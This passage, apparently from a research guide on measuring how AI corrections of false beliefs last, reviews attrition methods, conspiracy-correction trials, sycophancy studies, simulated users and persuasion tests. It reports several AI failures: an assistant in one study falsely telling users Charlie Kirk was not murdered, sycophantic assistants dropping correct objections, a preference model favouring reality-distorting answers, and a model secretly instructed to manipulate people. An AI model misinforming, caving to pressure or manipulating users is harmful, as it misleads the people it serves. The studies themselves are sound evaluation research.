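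It also helps to compare the people who dropped out with those who stayed. In the 2024 study, corrected participants who missed the two-month follow-up had started with almost the same belief as those who returned, but the two groups may still have responded differently to the conversation. Comparing their ratings from just after the correction, which researchers have for nearly everyone, would be more informative.

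When dropout rates differ between groups, researchers can use *Lee bounds*. Suppose 100 people receive a correction and 100 serve as controls. At the follow-up, 60 corrected people return with an average gain of 16 points, and 75 controls return with an average gain of 1 point. A simple comparison gives an effect of 15 points.

The control group has 15 extra people who might have left if the assistant had corrected them. Nobody knows who they are, so researchers remove 15 people from the control group in the two most extreme ways:

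| Control group | Average gain | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 people | 1 point | 15 points |
| Without the 15 who gained most | −1.75 points | 17.75 points |
| Without the 15 who gained least | 3.75 points | 12.25 points |

The effect is therefore between 12.25 and 17.75 points, before allowing for chance error. This method assumes that being corrected never makes anyone more likely to return. It also estimates the effect only for people who would return whichever group they were in, not for the 25 who would have left either way.

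Another approach gives more weight to returning participants who resemble those who dropped out. If only half of the participants with a certain age and level of belief return, each one who returns counts twice. This corrects only for differences that researchers have measured, such as age or initial belief.

### Carry-over to later events

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) dealt with these problems in two experiments on conspiracy theories about recent news. The first began three days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 people who held conspiratorial views about it. The second began six days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042 such people. Participants either talked with an AI that argued against their theory,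 read a list of known facts, or talked with the AI about something unrelated.

The AI had few facts, especially after the assassination attempt on Trump, whose attacker had left no manifesto. It relied more than usual on urging caution and asking questions. It lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second compared with the unrelated conversation, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list of facts.

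People were much more likely to abandon the first experiment if the AI argued with them. Of those assigned to this conversation, 32 left before the end, compared with 3 in the unrelated conversation and none who read the facts. The first group was about twice as large as each of the others, but that explains only a small part of the gap. In their main analysis, the researchers assumed that the conversation had no effect on those who left. They also calculated Lee bounds, a range of effects consistent with the uneven dropout. These supported an effect on people's belief in their own theories compared with the unrelated conversation. They also indicated an effect compared with the list of facts, but after allowing for chance error, that effect could have been zero.

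The follow-ups tested whether the correction carried over to new events. Two months after the first experiment, police caught a gunman hiding on Trump's property. Of 462 believers, 270 completed a survey about this second incident. Those who had argued with the AI about the first attempt had 0.48 times the other groups' odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.78).

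An earlier version of the paper, which covered only this experiment, described participants as half as likely to believe conspiracies about the new event. But an odds ratio of 0.48 means the odds were roughly halved, which is a smaller change than halving the probability. If 60% of the comparison group held the belief, that ratio would mean about 42% of the corrected group did, while halving the probability would give 30%.

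The second experiment did not repeat this result. About a month after the conversations about Kirk, 872 people answered questions about a new attack, a church shooting in Michigan. Conspiratorial belief was only 0.5 points lower in the corrected group, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, which was barely statistically significant. After the researchers gave more weight to people who resembled those who had not returned, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

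Costello and colleagues also asked whether people whose belief changed most during the session were less conspiratorial later. They estimated that the later difference in belief was 12% as large as the initial change for the church shooting and 19% as large for the other theories. For example, someone whose belief about Kirk fell by 10 points would be about 1.2 points less conspiratorial about the shooting than a similar person whose belief stayed the same. This isn't an estimate of the correction's effect, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people's beliefs changed. Open-minded people may have been both easier to persuade and less likely to suspect a plot the next time. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

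These figures measure carry-over to beliefs that the AI didn't correct, so none of them is a durability ratio. A person could remain convinced that there was no cover-up of Kirk's death and still suspect one in Michigan. Carry-over is a harder test than durability, and a correction that fails it may still have lasted.

Corrections about recent events can also be wrong. In 34 of the conversations after Kirk's death, the AI told people that he had not been murdered. If they believed it, it would have been best for the effect to disappear by the next day. Even an accurate correction can become outdated as investigators learn more, so researchers should check whether a belief still matches the evidence at the follow-up before they count it as a lasting success.

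### Three weeks of repeated challenge

All of these experiments tested a single conversation, but people return to the same assistant repeatedly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment that could serve as a model for studying repeated pushback. The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI.

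Participants with an AI had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each, four a week. They chose from 16 topics, each about a person who had done or was considering something questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three AIs used the same version of GPT-4o. The researchers made the challenging one by adding a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. None of the AIs remembered earlier conversations.

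Participants who talked with the challenging AI felt less understood than those who talked with the sycophantic one. They also found the conversations less helpful, felt worse afterwards and had weaker intentions to act on the advice. They were less certain of their own perspective, which might be good if their plans were unwise. But the sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly in certainty. Ibrahim and colleagues focused on comparisons with the sycophantic AI, so these results don't establish how much the challenging AI lowered certainty compared with a neutral AI or no AI.

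Ratings collected after each session provide more information about timing than a single survey would. Certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, so the difference between the groups did not come from a steady rise in certainty among people who used the sycophantic AI. People who used the sycophantic or neutral AI came to feel a little more understood. The three groups did not differ in emotional well-being.

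The experiment didn't measure durability, because the final survey came at the end of the three weeks of conversations. It also didn't test corrections of known errors. To adapt it, researchers could recruit people with a specific false belief and randomly assign them to receive one correction, several corrections spread over three weeks, or none. They could then stop the conversations and measure belief one, four and twelve weeks later. This would show whether repetition makes a correction last or only renews an effect that fades each time.

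Such a study would be vulnerable to attrition, since participants would have many chances to leave. In the three-week experiment, 15.7% of people with an AI failed to complete all 12 sessions, while 10% of those without one failed to complete both surveys. The researchers report no significant difference in attrition (p = 0.36), but their test result matches a comparison of three groups, presumably the three AIs. Among roughly 1,400 people, chance would be unlikely to produce a gap of 5.7 percentage points between those with and without an AI. But some gap is expected, because completing 12 conversations is harder than completing two surveys.

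Ibrahim and colleagues handled missing answers with a method that uses everything people reported before they left. It assumes that among people who gave the same earlier answers, leaving is unrelated to the answers they would have given later. That assumption would fail if people quit before rating a session because arguing with the challenging AI had upset them.

Participants could also earn a $10 bonus for completing every session, a reason to stay that ordinary users lack. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three AIs and chose which one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Outside a paid study, many of the people who most need repeated correction might switch to an assistant that agrees with them.

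## Simulated users as stand-ins for people

A *simulated user* is a language model instructed to play the person who receives a correction. Researchers can run thousands of conversations with simulated users without recruiting, paying or upsetting anyone, and without losing participants to attrition. In 2026, several teams investigated whether the results apply to people.

In the antibiotics case, a simulation would work like this:

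1. Researchers give a model a persona, such as a 34-year-old shop assistant with a cold, perhaps with scores from a personality test.
2. They give it a mistaken belief. For example, the persona is 80% sure that antibiotics cure colds, because the pills seemed to work last time.
3. The assistant they are testing objects to the plan to take leftover pills. The model playing the user can reply, and the conversation may continue for several turns.
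4. The researchers ask that model to rate the belief again, or to choose between taking the pills and leaving them in the cupboard.
5. They repeat this with many personas, and with a control conversation about something else.

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) published their prompts for a similar procedure. In the first prompt, they gave a model the age, background and personality of a real participant and asked it to rate a statement from 0 to 4 and give a reason. In the second, they repeated the persona, rating and reason, showed how other people had rated the statement and why, and asked for a new rating.

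This procedure can't measure how long a correction's effect lasts. Researchers could tell the model that four weeks have passed, but it would not have forgotten anything, so its answer would only be a guess about how people forget.

### Level, ranking and size

A simulation can be right about only some things. Suppose researchers test three assistants on people with mistaken beliefs, then repeat the test with three simulations. This hypothetical table gives the share of users who yield to a correction.

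| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C | What the simulation gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50% | 40% | |
| Simulation 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% | Ranking and differences |
| Simulation 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% | Ranking and average level |
| Simulation 3 | 49% | 50% | 51% | Average level |

Which of these matters depends on the decision. A health service might approve an assistant only if at least 90% of patients heed its warnings about dangerous drug combinations. That decision depends on the *level* of yielding, and Simulation 1 would lead the service to approve Assistant A even though only 60% of people would heed it.

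A company that wants the most effective of three assistants only needs the right ranking, so either of the first two simulations would do. But if Assistant A costs more to run, the company also needs to know the size of its advantage, and Simulation 2 shows a 30-point lead over Assistant B when the real lead is 10 points. Researchers also need the size to plan a trial with people. The formula used earlier for treatment failure gives about 36 people per group to detect a 30-point difference, but about 384 to detect a 10-point difference.

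A simulation that gets the level right for every assistant also gets the differences and the ranking right. The reverse isn't true, so the ranking is the easiest of the three to preserve. Measuring appropriate reliance is harder still, because the simulation must get the level right both when the assistant's objection is correct and when it is mistaken.

### Pairing people with their simulations

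Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared individual people with simulations of them. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three comments from Reddit, and rated their agreement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they found them.

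The researchers then simulated every participant with each of six models. The prompt contained the participant's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and real starting view, along with the same three comments. The table compares the simulated final ratings with the real ones, in steps on the five-point scale.

| Model | Average difference (people minus simulations) | Average error per person |
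|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

After the researchers corrected for testing six models, only Llama was significantly biased in one direction. The *p* values for the other five imply that their average bias is unlikely to be more than about 0.13 steps. These models can closely estimate a group's average final view when researchers already know where each person started.

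The simulations were much less accurate about individuals than about averages. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest error per person, because its overestimates of some people's ratings cancelled out its underestimates of others'. Some errors also cancelled out between topics and between sets of comments, so a study of a single topic could be more biased than the overall average suggests. A useful baseline for comparison is to assume that everyone keeps their starting view, which would have been exactly right for the many participants who did.

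All six models changed their ratings more often than people did, but their changes tended to be smaller. Researchers relying on the simulations would therefore have overestimated how many people the comments affected and missed some of the largest changes of mind. Most of the models also gave more neutral final ratings and fewer strong ones than people did.

The models could not predict which comments a person would find convincing. The average correlation between a participant's ranking and the simulation's ranking was between −0.04 and 0.02, depending on the model. This is evidence against using simulated users to choose between, for example, two explanations of why antibiotics don't cure colds. However, people disagreed so much about the comments that no single ranking could have matched many of them. The correlation measures agreement with individual participants, so a simulation might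 still predict which comment is more convincing on average.

The experiment also shows that a simulation can get the size of a difference wrong. Half the participants saw a statement in favour of universal basic income and half saw one against it. The wording made little difference to how people responded to the comments, as support for a basic income fell by 0.43 steps in the first group and 0.36 in the second. In the Gemini simulations, it fell by 0.54 and 0.05 steps, so researchers who studied only the simulations would have concluded that the wording mattered a great deal.

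### Where the starting belief comes from

The models did well on average only because Pohl and colleagues gave them each person's real starting view. In a further test, the models estimated this view from the person's demographic details, personality and familiarity with the topic. All six produced a distribution of starting views that differed significantly from the real one, with too few strong opinions. When the models updated these estimates, their final ratings were significantly biased too.

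Demographic details and personality scores contributed little, and what the person already believed mattered far more. When the researchers removed the details and scores from the prompts for three of the models but kept the person's real starting view, the accuracy of the average did not consistently change. Researchers who want to simulate a correction therefore still need to survey real people about the mistaken belief, though they could do this without correcting anyone.

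Long conversations are harder to simulate because only the user's starting view comes from a real person. If the assistant objects three times and the simulated belief changes each time, the second and third changes start from a belief that the simulating model invented. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting build-up of errors *simulation drift*. They infer this risk from their results but did not test multi-round conversations.

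Proma and colleagues also found that models were poor at guessing what people believe. They used 12 openly available models to simulate 341 participants from an earlier experiment responding to true and false statements about immigration and about oil and fuel. Even for the best model, the correlation between people's first ratings and the simulated ones was only 0.31.

These simulations were also more conformist than people. The researchers correlated each participant's change in rating with the gap between their first rating and the average rating of the others they saw. The correlation was about 0.32 among people. It was higher in 11 of the 12 models, significantly so in eight, and reached 0.55 in one.

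Models that reason at length before answering tended to disagree with the statements from the outset, giving an average first rating of 1.5, compared with 2.3 among people. Proma and colleagues point out that two-thirds of the statements were false, and that these models may have been better at recognising this. The same problem could affect any simulation of a correction. A model instructed to believe that antibiotics cure colds was still trained on many texts saying they don't, so it may accept the correction more easily than a person who has never heard the explanation.

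Neither experiment tested corrections by an AI. Pohl and colleagues used opinions without a right answer. The comments came from a public forum, so the models may have seen them, and people's reactions to them, during training. This would make simulations look more accurate than they would be with new material. The researchers therefore consider the failures more trustworthy than the successes.

### Deciding whether to rely on an answer

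Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether models could reproduce people's decisions rather than their ratings. They used results from Rel-A.I., a 2025 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues. In that study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a question and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI's wording expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, for 15 combinations of subject and certainty.

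Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice. In their main comparison, they labelled the options A and B and read the probability the model assigned to each letter, instead of having it write an answer. They ran every question twice, swapping the letters, because models may favour one letter regardless of what it stands for. Swapping them changed the reliance rates by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model.

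Averaged over the five subjects, the rates of reliance for people and two of the models were:

| Certainty expressed | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Moderate | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Weak | 9% | 11% | 0.3% |

Mistral Small was the most accurate of the four models tested this way, but its rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points across the 15 combinations. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the original study with new people would have changed the rates by about 2.5 points.

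Qwen 72B's rates were off by 30.9 points, but its ranking of the 15 combinations had a correlation of 0.87 with people's. Most of this agreement comes from the obvious pattern that people rely more on confident answers. A rule that uses only people's average rate for each degree of certainty, regardless of subject, has a correlation of 0.94. Wang and Hu derived this rule from the human results, so comparing it with Qwen 72B isn't fair, but it shows that a simulation can have a high correlation even if it captures only the largest effect.

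Both models got the size of the differences wrong. People relied on the AI 77 points more when it expressed strong rather than weak certainty, but the simulated difference was only 32 points with Mistral Small and 35 with Qwen 72B. When the AI expressed strong certainty, people relied on it 7 points more for college mathematics than for law, whereas the difference with Qwen 72B was 53 points. Even Mistral Small had an average error of 8.3 points on differences between subjects, compared with 4.6 points for simply assuming that the subject made no difference.

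In a separate test where models wrote their decisions as text, Wang and Hu gave the models varied personas, such as people who habitually check answers. For one small model, Phi 3.5 mini, this reduced the average error in reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased the error on differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2 points. Adjusting a simulation until it matches the overall level of reliance could therefore make it worse for comparing conditions.

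These results may not apply to the best current models. Wang and Hu tested only openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and leading commercial models are far more capable. The published Rel-A.I. materials also don't specify which expression of certainty went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. They had only group averages from 50 people to compare with, which makes small differences between subjects uncertain. These problems with the data probably don't explain why Mistral Small relied on confident answers half as often as people did, but a stronger model might match people more closely.

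### Customers who are too cooperative

The simulations described so far responded to a single block of text. In a conversation, a simulated user also decides what to mention, when to argue and when to give up. Developers already depend on simulated users of this kind in benchmarks such as τ-bench, where an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline and an online shop, and a language model plays the customer.

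Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared the results with those of 31 simulated customers, using the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8%.

The researchers call this an "easy mode". Simulated customers tended to volunteer all the necessary details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of people's. Just 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. People were more likely to blame the agent, while GPT-4o was more likely to suggest trying something else. The researchers counted these behaviours by applying word lists to whole conversations, so the counts don't show how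 customers reacted to particular mistakes.

Simulated users who are too cooperative are a serious flaw in a test of pushback. When an assistant tells a real user that her plan is mistaken, she may argue, and a sycophantic assistant may then withdraw a correct objection. A simulated user who accepts the first objection never argues, so an assistant that would give in to any complaint could score as well as one that would maintain a correct objection.

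More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human also failed to match real people. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions for the role. The researchers also tried to make GPT-5 mini more realistic by describing real customers' habits in its prompt. In a test on 50 tasks, some of its behaviours became more realistic but others became less so, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

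The result can also depend on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers who tested two agents with different simulated customers could mistake a gap this large for a difference between the agents.

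Seshadri and colleagues also tested people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, so simulated success averaged 50%. Success with American participants averaged 45.2%, but the gap was larger at some difficulty levels. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

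Regression to the mean probably explains part of the first gap. The researchers defined the hardest tasks as those where all five simulated attempts had failed, and a sixth attempt would have succeeded on some of them. Regression to the mean can't explain the second gap, because chance alone would not tend to push tasks with 60% success well below the overall average.

The simulation was also a worse substitute for some people than for others. Its average error across the difficulty levels was 11.7 percentage points for White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, a difference that testing with a single simulated customer would not have shown.

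Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than simulated ones. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers attributed 49% of the simulated failures to the agent alone and 40% to the customer alone. With people, they attributed 24% to the agent and 62% to the customer, who might have misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. Developers who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy when many real customers needed clearer explanations.

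*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports similar evidence about medical advice. Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the public to identify the illness in a medical scenario and choose what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used another source. In the 30 conversations they inspected, participants had often given the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models had sometimes given misleading answers. Conversations with simulated patients had not predicted these difficulties.

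Such omissions matter for corrections because an assistant can only object to a plan the user mentions. A simulated patient whose prompt says she plans to take leftover antibiotics is likely to bring them up, but a real patient might ask only whether she can drink alcohol with a cold.

None of these studies tested whether simulated users rank assistants correctly. Seshadri and colleagues used only one agent, and Zhou and colleagues used mainly one. If cooperative customers helped every assistant equally, the ranking would stay the same. But an assistant that handles vague or angry people badly probably gains more from cooperative ones than an assistant that handles them well.

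### Nine tests of persuasion

If two simulated tests both ranked assistants as people would, they would agree with each other. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) checked whether persuasion tests agree by running nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. In seven of the tests, GPT-4.1 mini played the person the model had to persuade.

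The nine tests put seven different models in first place. Eight of them produced reliable rankings when the researchers split the data in half, but the average correlation between those eight tests' rankings was only 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for random error. The tests tended to rank the smallest models as the least persuasive, but among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero.

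Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Some of the tests require manipulation, such as playing a con artist who talks someone into donating money. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the most capable models in the comparison, refused nearly every time. Refusals scored zero, so a persuasive model could rank first on one test and last on another because it refused to take part. Excluding refusals and empty responses raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

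This adjustment doesn't account for models that refuse indirectly. One test asks a model to write a paragraph in support of a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. The test measures persuasion, so it counts these corrections as failures, even though they are what a good assistant should write. When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

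The type of task seems to matter too. The rankings from five tests of rational persuasion, such as arguing for one side of a debate, had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other. The rankings from three tests of manipulation had an average correlation of 0.03 with each other and 0.06 with the rational ones. Models mostly refuse to manipulate, so refusals may explain some of this difference. The finding is also tentative because the researchers tried 18 ways of grouping just eight tests, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings.

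The choice of simulated user seems to have mattered less than the choice of task. The researchers repeated two of the tests on a small scale with a Claude model in place of GPT-4.1 mini, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. This doesn't show that either ranking matches people's responses, because two models can share the same errors. Still, to compare how well assistants correct mistakes, researchers should use a task in which the user holds a false belief and the assistant tries to correct it, rather than rely on a general persuasion score. They should also report refusals separately.

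### Finding failures and screening designs

Simulated users are still worth using because they are cheap and fast, and researchers can repeat tests with the same personas whenever a developer changes the assistant. They also let researchers study errors that would be dangerous to test on people, such as an assistant wrongly advising a patient to stop taking a prescribed drug. Zhou and colleagues criticize simulations but still recommend them for broad comparisons, followed by a smaller set of tasks with people.

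Simulated users are most reliable when researchers study the assistant's behaviour rather than the user's. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the most agreeable assistant was rarely right when a simulated user challenged its answers. That failure is real whether or not a person would have challenged the assistant that way. The same is true when an assistant never objects to a dangerous plan, or when it withdraws a correct objection after one complaint. Success is less informative than failure because real users might behave in ways that the simulation didn't include.

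Simulations can also help researchers narrow down designs. If a team has 40 versions of a correction, it can discard those that repeatedly lead to confused replies or contradict themselves after a few turns. Keeping only the version with the highest simulated belief change would be much riskier, because the models in the study by Pohl and colleagues were poor at predicting which comments people found convincing.

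### What validation would allow

To use simulated users for more than this, researchers would have to check them against people who hold the kind of mistaken belief being studied. They could survey these people, then randomly assign them to different assistants or to a control group. They would simulate each person from the same survey answers, fixing the model and prompts before seeing how people responded. The simulation would also have to work on topics and assistants that the researchers had not used to develop it.

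What the researchers could then conclude would depend on which comparison the simulation passed:

- To use simulated levels, its error for each assistant should be about as small as the difference between two samples of people. It should pass separately for correct and mistaken objections, and for each group of users who matter to the decision.
- To use simulated rankings, the order of the assistants should match people's order across many assistants. If there is no real correlation, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.5 with five assistants and 0.27 with fifteen, so a handful of assistants would prove little.
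- To use simulated differences, it should predict the gaps between assistants better than the assumption that all of them are equally effective. Mistral Small failed a test of this kind on differences between subjects.

A simulation that falls short can still be useful in combination with people. Researchers can run it on a large number of cases, pair some of those cases with real participants, and use the pairs to correct its bias:

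estimate = average simulated rating in all cases + average of (person's rating − simulated rating) in the paired cases

Suppose the average rating after a correction is 40 in 10,000 simulated cases, and 200 real participants give ratings that are 12 points higher on average than their simulations. Adding that difference gives an estimate of 52. This is a simple form of *prediction-powered inference*. The estimate can be accurate even if the simulation is badly biased, as long as the 200 people represent the group of interest.

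How much a simulation reduces the number of people a study needs depends on how well it predicts individuals' ratings. If the correlation between people's ratings and the simulated ones is *r*, the best weighting of the simulated ratings reduces the variance of the estimate by a share of up to *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, researchers could achieve the same precision with up to 64% fewer people. With a correlation of 0.3, the reduction would be at most 9%. These figures apply only if researchers have no other information about the participants. A person's rating before the correction often predicts their rating afterwards well, so a simulation helps only if it predicts something that the earlier rating doesn't.

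Validation would apply only to the model, prompts, topics and groups of people that the researchers tested. They would have to repeat it when they replaced the model, because even switching from one Claude model to another changed the success rate by almost 9 percentage points in the study by Seshadri and colleagues.

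## Judging the response text alone: what it saves and what it misses

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and simulated users can't yet replace them. Text-only evaluation avoids both problems, because graders need only the assistant's responses. Its defenders can also argue that it measures the right thing:

1. A developer controls what the assistant writes, but not what users do with it.
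2. An assistant owes a mistaken user a correct and clear objection, and nothing more.
3. Graders can score text cheaply and as often as they like.
4. Developers should therefore judge corrections by their text.

### Control and duty

Developers' lack of control over users is a weak reason to ignore what happens to them. A drug company controls only what goes into a pill, but it still has to find out what the pill does to patients. Whoever deploys an assistant also controls more than its wording. At Penda Health's clinics, for example, clinical officers often ignored valid alerts until managers began coaching them.

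The claim about what an assistant owes is harder to dismiss. If the woman with the cold reads a clear explanation and takes the antibiotics anyway, that is her decision. An evaluation that marked the assistant down for her decision would favour assistants that pressure people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* is the harm of manipulation in itself, because it undermines a person's ability to reason. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the manipulation works and leaves the person worse off. By the same reasoning, an honest objection can be the right response even when the user ignores it.

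However, an objection is clear only if its readers understand it, and some readers in the experiment by Wu and colleagues were wrong about which side the AI had taken. So even if an assistant is only obliged to be truthful and clear, evaluators need to ask some readers what they understood. This takes one question right after the response, which is much less work than tracking beliefs or actions.

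Graders can judge whether an objection is true only by checking its content against the evidence and the user's circumstances. The size of a belief change doesn't show whether the objection was true, since the AI in the experiments by Costello and colleagues could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. Researchers who measure outcomes therefore still have to evaluate the text to tell a correction from a successful deception.

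### How far to trust the grader

Scoring text saves work only once researchers know they can trust the grader. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to detect manipulative techniques in AI responses. To check its verdicts on 499 responses, they collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers and more from experts and their own team. They had validated the grader on conversations about public policy, so they did not rely on it in their experiments on finance and health.

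Models can also give higher scores to the wrong responses. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a *preference model*, which scores responses during an assistant's training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes gave higher scores to responses that were more likely to distort a user's view of reality or to take over decisions that depended on the user's values.

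Goodhart's law can also affect repeated scoring, as may have happened in the first Penda study. If developers adjust an assistant until it scores well, it may learn to write what the grader gives high scores to without getting any better at correcting people. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some test questions and graders out of training.

### Whether ratings identify the better message

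A developer who cares only about duty only needs to check that an objection is correct and clear. But a developer who uses text scores to choose between two such objections must also assume that the higher-scoring one will have the greater effect.

Health campaigners and advertisers have relied on a version of this premise for decades. Before a campaign, they show people draft messages, ask how convincing each one is, and use the highest-rated one. Researchers call this rating *perceived effectiveness*, as distinct from *actual effectiveness*, which is the change a message produces in attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

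In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages that had been both rated and tested for effectiveness. The message with the better rating was also the more effective one in 58% of pairs. Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023) point out in *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* that this was not significantly better than guessing. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 66%. Even at 66%, the better-rated message would be the less effective one in about a third of pairs.

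Some of these mismatches may be due to errors in measuring actual effectiveness rather than to bad ratings. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) found, across 1,149 studies, that message design choices typically make a difference of only about *d* = 0.2. If a study compares two messages that differ by this much, with 50 people in each group, the worse message will look better by chance about 16% of the time. If every pair in O'Keefe's review had that 16% chance of being put in the wrong order, ratings that matched the measured order in 58% of pairs would have matched the true order in about 62%, which is still a poor record.

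Jongenelis and colleagues think the evidence on ratings is mixed partly because researchers have asked different questions. They cite an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived and actual effectiveness. In their own study, they showed each of 3,001 Australian drinkers one of three messages, such as "Keep count of your drinks", and asked six questions about it. Three weeks later, 1,749 of them reported how often they had followed its advice.

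After adjusting for earlier behaviour, the researchers found that people who said the message made them stop and think were more likely to follow the advice (standardised coefficient 0.16). Whether people found the message easy to understand did not predict what they did (0.03), which is awkward for text-only evaluation because clarity is one of the first things a rubric would include. But almost everyone found these short slogans easy to understand, with an average rating of 4.26 out of 5, so the ratings varied too little to predict much. Clarity could matter more in a long explanation of why antibiotics don't cure colds.

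O'Keefe's reply to evidence of this kind is that it compares people, whereas someone choosing a message needs to compare messages. People who already want to drink less may rate every message highly and then drink less whichever one they saw. In this hypothetical example, equal numbers of open-minded and stubborn readers see one of two explanations about leftover antibiotics:

| | Average rating of explanation X | Leave the pills after X | Average rating of explanation Y | Leave the pills after Y |
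|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded readers | 5 | 80% | 4 | 90% |
| Stubborn readers | 3 | 20% | 2 | 30% |
| All readers | 4 | 50% | 3 | 60% |

Across individual readers, the correlation between rating and action is about 0.5, higher than in the meta-analysis. Yet a campaigner who chose an explanation by its ratings would pick X, and fewer people would leave the pills in the cupboard. When O'Keefe instead compared how messages ranked on perceived and actual effectiveness, the average correlation across 35 studies was about −0.05.

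These studies asked people how convincing a message was, so they are a reason to distrust any part of a rubric that rates how persuasive, compelling or effective a response seems. They didn't test rubrics that check whether a response is accurate, and they give no reason to distrust those. The failure of simulated users to predict which comments people found convincing also matters less than it seemed to, because even a simulation that predicted those opinions perfectly might not identify the comments that changed people's minds.

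### Manipulative techniques and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues measured both the text and its effects in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that had secret instructions to promote one side.

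In one version of these instructions, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it the same kind of secret goal but did not mention the techniques, and told it not to deceive people or make up information. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

The grader looked for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, and false urgency. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of responses contained at least one when the researchers had asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they had not. Both versions of the model were better than the cards at moving people towards the model's position and getting them to agree to sign a petition. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes, despite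 the gap in how often they used manipulative techniques.

A small difference is still possible. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 1,120 people talked with each version about policy, which is enough to detect a gap of roughly 6 percentage points in willingness to sign, but not one of 2 or 3. The comparison also involves only two sets of instructions to one model, so it can't show how closely manipulation and effect are related across models.

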